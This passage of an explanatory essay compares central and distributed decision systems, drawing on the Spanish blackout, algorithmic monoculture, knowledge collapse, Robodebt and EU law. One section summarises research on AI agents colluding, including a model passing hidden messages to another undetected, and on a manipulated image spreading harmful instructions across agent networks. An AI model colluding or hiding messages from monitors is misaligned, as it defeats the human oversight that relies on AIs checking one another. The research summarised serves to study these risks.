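Other parts of the system were poorly coordinated. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little margin before generators began to disconnect. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, although most could have responded to the voltage instead. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had required this capability for many years but had not used it.

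Spain had a central operator, but some of its controls were too slow, and the fast local controls did not work well together. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends closer coordination and more data sharing. The expert panel also wants generators to respond better to changes in voltage, which would strengthen local control. ENTSO-E's president said that "there is no single cause" (Euronews, 2026), so it is hard to tell whether any one of these changes would have prevented the blackout.

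The cascade stopped near the French border when the lines disconnected. This came too late to help Spain and Portugal, but it protected the rest of Europe from significant disturbance, apart from a small area of south-west France that briefly lost power.

### When the connected systems are AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

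Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which differ on which side drivers should move to for an ambulance. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule would have worked if both copies had followed it. A central body could prevent this kind of failure by choosing a common rule and leaving every other decision to the agents.

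Conflict arises when agents with different goals reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In the GovSim simulations, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the agents kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues point out that when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more. Grain agencies could do the same in a bad year, each hoarding because its neighbours have started to.

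Collusion is cooperation that the people affected don't want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an algorithm can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Collusion also threatens arrangements in which AI systems check one another. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time. *Colosseum* (2026) examines how to audit agents for collusion.

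More capable models should miscoordinate less, since they communicate and predict one another better. Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may not reduce conflict and collusion, because it may make agents better at pursuing goals that clash with the common good.

Agents can also pass errors along whatever their goals. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then used the results to answer factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which could easily look acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. This is an example of what Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent's mistakes become the next agent's inputs.

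Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image set off harmful instructions that spread through a network of up to a million agents during the agents' routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubled each round, for example, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million.

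These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are out of date. In 2026, Ross and colleagues tested a false report in a simulated market with newer models, but every trader read the report directly instead of receiving it from another trader.

### Circuit breakers, spare capacity and modules

A circuit breaker, such as the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, automatically stops an activity when something moves too far or too fast. This gives people and programs time to check whether a price makes sense. But anyone who urgently needs to trade has to wait, and the pause can drive away some of the offers the market needs. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the current version of the safeguard. When the safeguard pauses futures trading, the exchange also cancels the batches of quotes standing in the related options markets and refuses new batches until a few seconds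 after futures trading resumes.

Circuit breakers can also cause a cascade. The Spanish generators that disconnected at high voltage were protecting their own equipment, but each disconnection worsened conditions for those still connected. A breaker's designers therefore need to consider what the rest of the system loses when it trips. Grain stores that refuse excess load limit this loss because they keep supplying as much as they can.

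Spare capacity lets the remaining parts absorb a failure. If ten stores share the load equally and must survive k failures, each needs 10/(10 − k) times the capacity it normally uses, which is 1.25 times for two failures and 1.43 times for three. In normal weeks, 20% or 30% of the total capacity stands idle. Each owner pays for its own spare capacity, but much of the benefit goes to the others, so owners who decide separately will tend to build too little. A central body could require more, but the capacity must also be available in time, which Spain's unused reactors were not.

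Helbing recommends dividing a system into modules because this limits how far a failure can spread. Suppose that the ten stores now have a capacity of 1.25. As a single group, they would survive any two failures. But if they are split into two groups of five that share load only within the group, they survive two failures only if each group has one. There is a 4 in 9 chance that both failures are in the same group, in which case its three other stores would each have to carry 5/3 ≈ 1.67, and the whole group would fail.

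With three failures, the two smaller groups do better than the single group. Each remaining store in the single group would have to carry 1.43, so they all fail, while one of the two smaller groups always survives. Dividing the system into modules makes moderate failures more damaging but protects against total collapse.

Some links can stay open in normal times and close only in an emergency, as the lines between Spain and France did. An equivalent rule for the grain agencies would stop exports when the world price jumps. This would protect countries with full reserves from a run on their grain, but cut off countries with failed harvests when they most needed imports.

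## What is lost when everyone uses the same adviser

A shared adviser can do harm even if it never breaks down and is right more often than the people it replaces. Its users may all turn down the same applicants, lose the benefit of a second opinion, and stop trying options it ranks low.

### Whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) reports that more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used the same automated tool to screen job candidates. Creel and Hellman first consider one employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is bad for the employer, but they argue that it doesn't wrong the candidates, because employers have no duty to pursue their own interests well. Rejected candidates can also apply elsewhere, but not if every employer uses the same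 rule. They think exclusion on that scale needs a justification that a silly rule cannot provide.

Such rules can arise by accident. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a model's training data all happened to be poor employees. The model may then learn to reject everyone from that college. Tests for discrimination could miss this, because the graduates need not belong to any legally protected group. Having several competing models might not help either, since rivals often train on the same data.

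Creel and Hellman's remedy is to choose at random among several good models. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice, so each model makes one mistake. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, Juan has a 1 in 32 chance of being rejected by five employers in a row, and the employers lose no accuracy.

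In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed. Once one firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the top candidate at the next. In their example, two firms have one job each, and Firm 1 chooses first among candidates A, B and C. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

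- With one shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C goes without a job in the two that put C last.
- With two separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Firm 1 ranks A first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 ranks B above C in three of its six, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs in which C loses out. Another six pairs have B hired first and A ranked above C, so the total is 12.

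C has a one in three chance of being left out whether the firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. Separate algorithms can also exclude someone whom neither ranks last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then Firm 1 takes A, Firm 2 takes C, and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, B is left out again.

This addresses the worry about how many people are excluded better than the worry about who they are. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. But people can't change which college they attended, so an algorithm that wrongly penalises them for it could disadvantage the same person for years. Separate algorithms would probably not all make that mistake, unless they learned it from the same data.

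The reply also fails where the number of places isn't fixed. If every firm hires anyone who scores above a set level, separate algorithms get more people hired, though Hedden and Raghavan point out that this amounts to assuming more jobs. They treat lending like hiring because lenders have limited money. However, a bank that can borrow more when more good customers apply is closer to a firm that hires everyone above a set level.

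Cohen and colleagues describe loans in this second way, as several tries at the same benefit. Suppose that each of five lenders wrongly rejects a reliable borrower 10% of the time. All five will reject the borrower 0.001% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they share a model. Extra tries help unreliable borrowers too. If each lender wrongly approves such a borrower 10% of the time, at least one of five independent lenders will do so 41% of the time.

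State benefits differ even more from jobs. Everyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to them, so a wrongful refusal does not free a place for someone else. A claimant usually can't apply to another agency, so the right of appeal is more important.

### How a better adviser can leave its users worse off

A shared adviser can also lower the average quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The paper proves that, under two conditions, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

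In an example using one of the paper's ranking models, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the firms' own evaluators and by 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluators therefore put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
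|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each then gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 it would get if both used their own evaluators, because separate evaluators give the best candidate two independent chances. If the shared algorithm ranks that candidate last, neither firm hires them. This happens 12.4% of the time, while separate evaluators both miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time.

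The loss in this example is about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in one case with two firms, and a tiny loss (0.551 against 0.552) in a case with three. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators. It also depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In a simulation with 15 candidates, a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

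Later work puts an upper bound on this loss. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that the price of anarchy is at most two, which means that firms choosing freely get at least half of the best possible total, and often much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that the loss is "not that bad". These ratios are meaningful only if the hires have positive total value. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which the firms could have gained overall but their free choices produced a net loss.

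All of these losses are measured against evaluators who make independent errors. Both people and AI models often make the same mistakes, so real firms lose less by sharing an adviser.

### One system built from many

A single system can still draw on many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan suggest an ensemble, which combines the scores of many separate systems. In their simulations, each of 1,000 candidates had a true value, and every evaluation contained a random error. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many evaluations. They did slightly worse when each firm used its own evaluation, and somewhat worse still when they all shared a single one.

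The ensemble won because every decision used all the information. Each evaluation's error had a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging 25 independent evaluations would reduce that to 0.5/√25 = 0.1. When 25 firms keep their evaluations to themselves, each choice relies on a single evaluation, so the standard deviation remains 0.5.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such a system is practical. One firm might give candidates a personality test and another might search their social media, but these data may not be useful enough to justify collecting them centrally. Including hiring managers' judgement would mean asking all of them, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They expect competition to limit the harm instead, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm misses.

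An ensemble would be easier to build for grain agencies, which could average their 100 harvest forecasts. But the average would stay useful only while the agencies kept making their own forecasts. There would be none left to average if they came to trust it so much that they closed their forecasting offices.

A similar problem arises when an AI system learns from people who have already taken its advice. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each make one independent observation, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's current beliefs and gives everyone a summary. If the members of a large group listen mostly to each other, their beliefs already count for too much, and the summary passes this imbalance on to everyone else.

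The model compares the final consensus with the plain average of the original observations. Some ranges of training weights reliably improve the consensus across different social networks if the AI system retrains slowly, but none do if it retrains too quickly. Local systems, each trained on people who know about one topic, improve learning in every environment the model covers. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, though the global system could still do better on the others.

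### Trying options that look worse

Anyone who chooses repeatedly has to balance exploitation (taking the option with the best record so far) against exploration (trying a less certain one that may turn out better). Suppose a new way of storing grain is better than the old one but fails in its first few trials. Agencies that always choose the method with the better record will drop the new one and never collect the data that would correct their mistake.

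If all 100 agencies share one record, they all drop the new method together. Suppose instead that they form five groups with separate records, and each group has a 20% chance of dropping it for good. All five then drop it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But a group that drops the better method keeps losing grain until someone compares the records.

Perhaps the most convincing objection to a shared algorithm, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that its users may not find out which option is better. They simulated 1,000 people who chose in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record in their own group. With more separate groups, the combined results more often showed which option was better. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that, over a long enough period, a single group is more likely than several to miss the better option.

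The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that groups of scientists who share results with fewer colleagues can be more reliable, though slower, than groups in which everyone sees every result. In a less connected group, an unlucky early result discourages only a few people, while others continue to test the idea. But good results also take longer to spread, which matters more when the problem is urgent, such as a famine.

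A central system could explore on purpose. Some algorithms give uncertain options a bonus, so that the system keeps trying them until there is enough evidence to reject them. A grain authority could ask five countries to test a new storage method and compensate them for any losses, whereas a country deciding alone might leave the risk to its neighbours. Hedden and Raghavan worry that users would reject an adviser that gave them worse results now to improve its later advice. However, they note that Google and Netflix already experiment on their users in this way without losing them.

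Hiring forces some exploration in any case, since two firms can't employ the same person. In another simulation, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Separate algorithms still hired better people and revealed more about the candidates than one shared algorithm of similar quality. An ensemble hired much better people than either and revealed about as much as the separate algorithms. So in these simulations, separate systems helped mainly by bringing extra information, which a single system could also use if it had access to it.

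### Whether people stop producing knowledge

AI advice may also reduce the information available to pool. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work on a problem themselves usually learn some of both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, also learns something that could help many others but gains little from writing it up.

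In their model, AI gives people good advice about their own cases, so they make less effort. At first they are no worse off. But their effort also produced general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, measured by the precision of its best estimate, and let c be what each generation's effort adds. If the rate of change is set at 1/30 for illustration, the next generation's stock is given by

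1/X_next = 1/(X + c) + 1/30

With c = 5, the stock settles at 10, because 1/15 + 1/30 = 1/10. If AI advice halves the contribution to 2.5, the stock falls to 7.5. It may fall further, because the facts of a particular case are less useful to people who lack the general knowledge to interpret them. They then have even less reason to make an effort, so c falls again.

If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, the stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing, which Acemoglu and his co-authors call knowledge collapse. In the model, the disutility of effort e is eᵅ/α. When α is below 1.25, additional effort gets only slightly harder as people do more, so small changes in its rewards change their effort a lot, and a small stock of knowledge disappears. When α is above 1.25, a small stock recovers. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses this condition, which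 summaries of the model often leave out.

Evidence from outside the model is suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI. Another study found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics for which ChatGPT was a good substitute. But less activity doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, since many of the questions people stopped posting may have been repeats.

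The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, although the paper mentions that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In a version where AI produces some general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge could still fall sharply, but not to zero.

Splitting one adviser into a hundred would not remove this danger, because people reduce their effort whenever the advice is good, no matter how many systems provide it. Wider pooling of what people learn, however, always helps in the model, which supports a shared store of knowledge like the one Wells wanted, provided people still have a reason to contribute.

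A more drastic remedy is to make the advice less accurate. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the model's policy results describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents that give personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap would give today's patients worse medical advice to protect knowledge for later patients. That is hard to justify without better evidence that a collapse is likely.

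### Whether AI errors pass into human forecasts

People might keep making their own judgements but gradually absorb the errors of the AI systems they consult. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three AI models made similar errors on 568 of its questions, so people who copied any of the models would have moved their estimates in roughly the same direction.

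Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But it would have moved towards the truth anyway as news came in, and the models' forecasts were partly accurate, so the shift could have happened without the models' influence.

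Spiro therefore estimated the effect of the models' forecasts separately from the movement towards the actual outcome. When a model's forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's earlier forecast, the crowd moved up by only about half a point more than it otherwise would have. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The data are also consistent with a movement of up to about 1.5 points in the same example. The test compared forecasts made only a few months after ChatGPT's launch with those of later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which nobody could have consulted at the time.

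Metaculus users also had good reason to ignore the models. The users' average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model tested (0.161). People who know less than their adviser may be more likely to copy it.

Some of the influence may run from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors already varied between topics in much the same way as the models' errors did (a correlation of 0.87), perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but neither result is reliable, because there were only five topics and 60 later questions.

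### Advice that asks questions

The philosopher Philipp Koralus wants AI advisers to help people think, rather than simply adopt the advisers' conclusions. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), he argues that science and markets owe much of their success to decentralised learning, in which many people try things, see the results and adjust. In the long run, this ability to adapt matters most, even more than the quality of today's answers. A central adviser has a model of the world built in, and people who always follow it have fewer chances to discover where that model is wrong.

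Koralus gives the example of employers who enrol their staff in a pension plan by default. The default may suit most people today, but it also gives them less practice at planning their finances. If the economy changes and the default becomes a bad choice, they may be slow to notice. Tailoring the advice to each person doesn't solve this if one body still sets the aims. Tailoring also makes the advice harder to criticise in public, because no two people see the same version.

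Koralus's alternative works like a philosophy tutor, who raises questions that a student has overlooked. The student may still disagree with the tutor. The aim is a judgement that the student would keep after considering the other relevant questions. Koralus also wants people to own their AI systems, keep their conversations private and choose from competing products. The systems could learn from one another, but only with their users' permission.

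Koralus has not tested this design. The design would preserve some of the effort that knowledge collapse removes, but that effort takes time, and a busy official may prefer an adviser that gives an answer. The system could also manipulate people through its questions, as Koralus acknowledges, so it would have to aim at the truth. If 100 grain agencies all used the same tutor, they might reach different decisions but still overlook the same question.

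## How a wrong decision is noticed, challenged and reversed

Even a well-designed adviser will sometimes be wrong. The amount of harm depends on contestability, the practical ability of the people affected to get a decision explained, challenge it, and have it reviewed and reversed. Much of the experience with contesting automated decisions comes from welfare offices, which automated early in many countries.

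### Five steps

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, tests Australian law by imagining a new faulty system and asking where a challenge to it would fail. With a separate step for the reasons, a successful challenge has five steps:

1. The person learns of the decision, and that a machine had a part in it.
2. The person gets reasons specific enough to dispute.
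3. The case reaches a reviewer who can disagree.
4. The person gets a remedy, such as a refund.
5. Someone corrects the fault for everyone else it affected.

If each of the first four steps works for 80% of the people who reach it, only 41% of those with a valid complaint get a remedy (0.8⁴). The table compares how each step works when one system makes all the decisions and when many systems share them.

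| Step | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | One public notice can cover every case | People can compare results, but may not know which system decided |
| Getting reasons | One log holds the answer, if the owner keeps it and opens it | Each body may hold only part of the answer |
| Reaching a reviewer | There may be no independent second opinion, and the owner may judge its own errors | Another system can give a second opinion, but each may need its own appeal |
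| Getting a remedy | One owner is responsible | The person may be able to go elsewhere, but each body can blame another |
| Correcting the fault for others | One repair reaches everyone | Each owner has to find and repair its own fault |

If one bank refuses a loan and another approves it, the borrower has some evidence that the first was wrong and no longer needs to prove it. Borrowers lose this remedy when the banks share a model, and welfare claimants rarely have another agency to apply to.

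Responsibility can also get lost between systems. Carney cites research on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, which depends on data that employers report to the tax office and the tax office passes on. The official who answers a claimant's questions may know little about how the result came about, and may need someone else to correct it.

Universal Credit also shows that fixing a fault can still be expensive when the repair is needed in only one place. Payments to people with irregular earnings swung sharply when they received their wages outside the period in which they had earned them. After adverse findings about this, the government refused to change the system, saying that rebuilding it would cost too much.

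### How Robodebt produced false debts

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. In July 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded that the scheme's method of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took annual income from tax records and assumed it had been earned evenly through the year. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13. The year's income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the system calculates that each of those 13 payments should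 have been $200 lower and bills the person for 13 × $200 = $2,600 that they don't owe.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that a debt wasn't real, sometimes with payslips that were years old, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. Some people could not respond because of disability or distress.

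According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, gave lower estimates of about 433,000 people and A$1.73 billion. It also found that the government had pursued about 381,000 of those people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

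### The warnings

Officials had good reason to doubt the scheme before it began. The table draws on Carney and on the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the commission's report.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A government lawyer advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Officials removed the mention of averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet ministers |
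| 2014 | The department's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Work on the scheme sped up |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | Officials dropped a written briefing for the head of the department |
| 2016–17 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, reported that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | The head of the department did not engage with the concerns, the commission found |
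| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme | Two departments deceived the Ombudsman's office |

The commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. The deaths may have prompted reviews of the individual cases, but neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole.

### Why the tribunal did not stop it

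People who disputed a debt could go to an independent tribunal after an internal review. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 in total, got that far. Even so, about 210 of the tribunal's first-level rulings found the scheme unlawful. The first four steps therefore worked for a few people, but the fifth failed for everyone else.

The government appealed none of those rulings. First-level hearings were private and their reasons unpublished, but an appeal would have led to a public hearing and ruling. The commission found that the government avoided appeals because a public defeat could have invalidated the whole scheme. The department also delayed or refused to make the formal decisions that people needed before they could go to the tribunal.

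Splitting the scheme up might have made the fault harder to find. Suppose 1,000 separate offices had each raised 794 false debts by the same method. At the same rate of appeal, about 67% of the offices would never have faced the tribunal, and those that lost would have had no power to correct the others. With one system, a single ruling can settle every case, but the owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent that ruling.

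Although the department ran a single system, it had no usable log of which tribunal cases involved averaging, so staff later had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. Nobody knows how many people gave up after losing an internal review.

### What ended the scheme

In November 2019, the Federal Court ruled that Robodebt was unlawful, and the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020, the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Carney points out that the scheme ended on a point of law. The courts might not have stopped a lawful scheme that was just as inaccurate.

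Compensation took much longer. A class action (a single lawsuit for many people) led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The applicants later sought to reopen that settlement because further evidence led them to consider it unfair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments that need individual assessment will start only in mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot.

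### What a simple rule can show about AI

The commission called Robodebt "a system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Carney describes it as little more than an old data-matching process without the human investigators. Because Robodebt was not modern AI, it provides no evidence about how often AI makes mistakes.

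These obstacles to correction had little to do with how the computer reached its answer, though. Private rulings, a reversed burden of proof and an owner with savings to protect would hinder a challenge to any automated system. Modern AI could make a challenge harder still. Anyone who learned that the system used averaging could check its answer with pencil and paper, which is not possible with a large AI model.

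An automated system can also make many decisions before the first complaint is answered. Carney reports that the scheme could raise 20,000 debts in a week, about as many as staff had previously calculated in a year. This must have been a peak rate, since it would have reached the scheme's total in 40 weeks. The department allowed 49 days for an internal review, and at the peak rate the scheme could raise another 140,000 debts in that time.

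### Whether reviewers overrule the machine

Many safeguards rely on a person to check the system's advice. The Robodebt tribunal showed that reviewers can disagree with the system when they are independent and reconsider the whole case. Human involvement achieved less inside the department. In 2017 the department added a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt, but staff still worked within a scheme that used averaging.

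Some reviewers cannot replace a system's decision with their own. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a newer Australian system in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again.

Reviewers may also accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

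The way an organisation arranges its reviews can also affect how many errors they catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of automation caught more errors. The task had much lower stakes than a decision about a welfare payment or a grain release, but busy officials would plausibly also disagree less if disagreeing took more work than agreeing. A rule that officials must justify every departure from the system's advice, though meant to strengthen review, could therefore weaken it.

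Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a Wisconsin county trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessments did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. The result suggests that experienced decision-makers can keep their own judgement when an algorithm advises them, though bail hearings in one county may not be typical.

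A high rate of overruling is not a good sign in itself, because reviewers also change correct decisions. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but spoils 2% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044

so checking every case only reduces errors from 5% to 4.4%. Now suppose that the same reviewer sees only cases in which someone has complained, and half of those decisions are wrong. The error rate among them falls from 50% to 26%. A right of appeal can therefore make better use of reviewers than a routine check of everything, provided that the people with valid complaints know enough to appeal.

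### Rights to an explanation and a review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

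The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company can add an employee who approves whatever the computer suggests. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that its clients made the decisions, but the lender had relied on her score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

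This ruling matters when many bodies decide separately but use the same model. It lets people challenge the shared supplier, not just each lender, and one repair by the supplier could help everyone. In a 2025 case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

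Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and welfare, when the decision has significant adverse effects. But it does not entitle the person to a new decision, so it helps with the second step more than with the third or fourth.

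In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for these high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, from August 2026 to December 2027. The right to an explanation still appears to be in force in December 2026, because the original postponement proposal left Article 86's start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also due to be postponed, so companies could argue that the right cannot yet be used. Even if they lose that argument, they may not have kept the records needed for a good explanation.

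The AI Act, as quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026), requires the final decision in court to remain a human one. Corbo warns that if all legal bodies come to use the same model, small errors could accumulate and create bad precedents. An appeal to a human judge would then be a weaker second opinion than it seems, because the judge might consult the model that produced the original decision.

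In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, public business rules and a body to audit automated decisions. Carney finds that reforms since then have helped most with individual appeals. A new tribunal can publish its rulings and refer wider faults to the government, which must report on its response within three months, but nothing guarantees that the government will correct the fault. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when programs use personal information in decisions with significant effects, but they do not have to explain how those programs work.

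### Decisions about a whole country or the planet

These rights suit a refused loan much better than a grain release. Suppose a harvest forecast is too high, so the central system releases too much grain and bread is expensive the following spring. Nobody receives a letter about the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the system used forecasts and stock levels, not personal data. Grain reserves are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 86 of that Act also excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, even though their failures can affect whole populations.

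The harm is also spread too thinly for individual claims. If the mistake costs two billion people $5 each, the total is $10 billion, but hardly anyone would go to court over $5. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly criticises rules built on individual rights because they treat harms as separate violations and miss how AI reorganises decisions at scale. The paper's argument is conceptual, but the grain example fits it well.

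A successful appeal would also affect other countries, because the central grain system sets all 100 releases together. Cancelling one person's false debt, by contrast, leaves every other debt unchanged. If one country wins the right to keep another 10,000 tonnes, the others must release more or accept a higher price, so a fair reviewer would have to hear from all of them. The review would also have to be quick, because countries cannot recover grain that people have already eaten, and a 49-day review would cover seven weekly releases.

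National agencies are better placed than individuals to challenge a wrong decision. They have more at stake, and those that still employ their own forecasters can check the system's figures before they release anything. But under central control they must persuade the body in charge, which may refuse to correct its system.

Under distributed control, an agency that distrusts its own AI system can overrule it the same day, but has much less influence over a neighbour's system. If a large exporter wrongly holds back grain on its AI system's advice, families in importing countries usually have no right to appeal to the exporter's courts.

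## Races and lone actors as reasons for a single centre

When many bodies decide separately, any one of them may be able to harm all the others, as an exporter does when it wrongly holds back grain. A single centre could forbid such an action, and this may be the strongest safety argument for central control. People apply this argument mainly to the development of AI itself, because one careless or hurried developer might endanger everyone.

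### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that a temporary ban on grain exports would start a worldwide panic. Ten large exporters each want what is best for the world, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a ban would calm the market. If each of n exporters makes this mistake independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them imposes a ban is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance is 5% with one exporter, 40% with ten, and 99.4% with a hundred.

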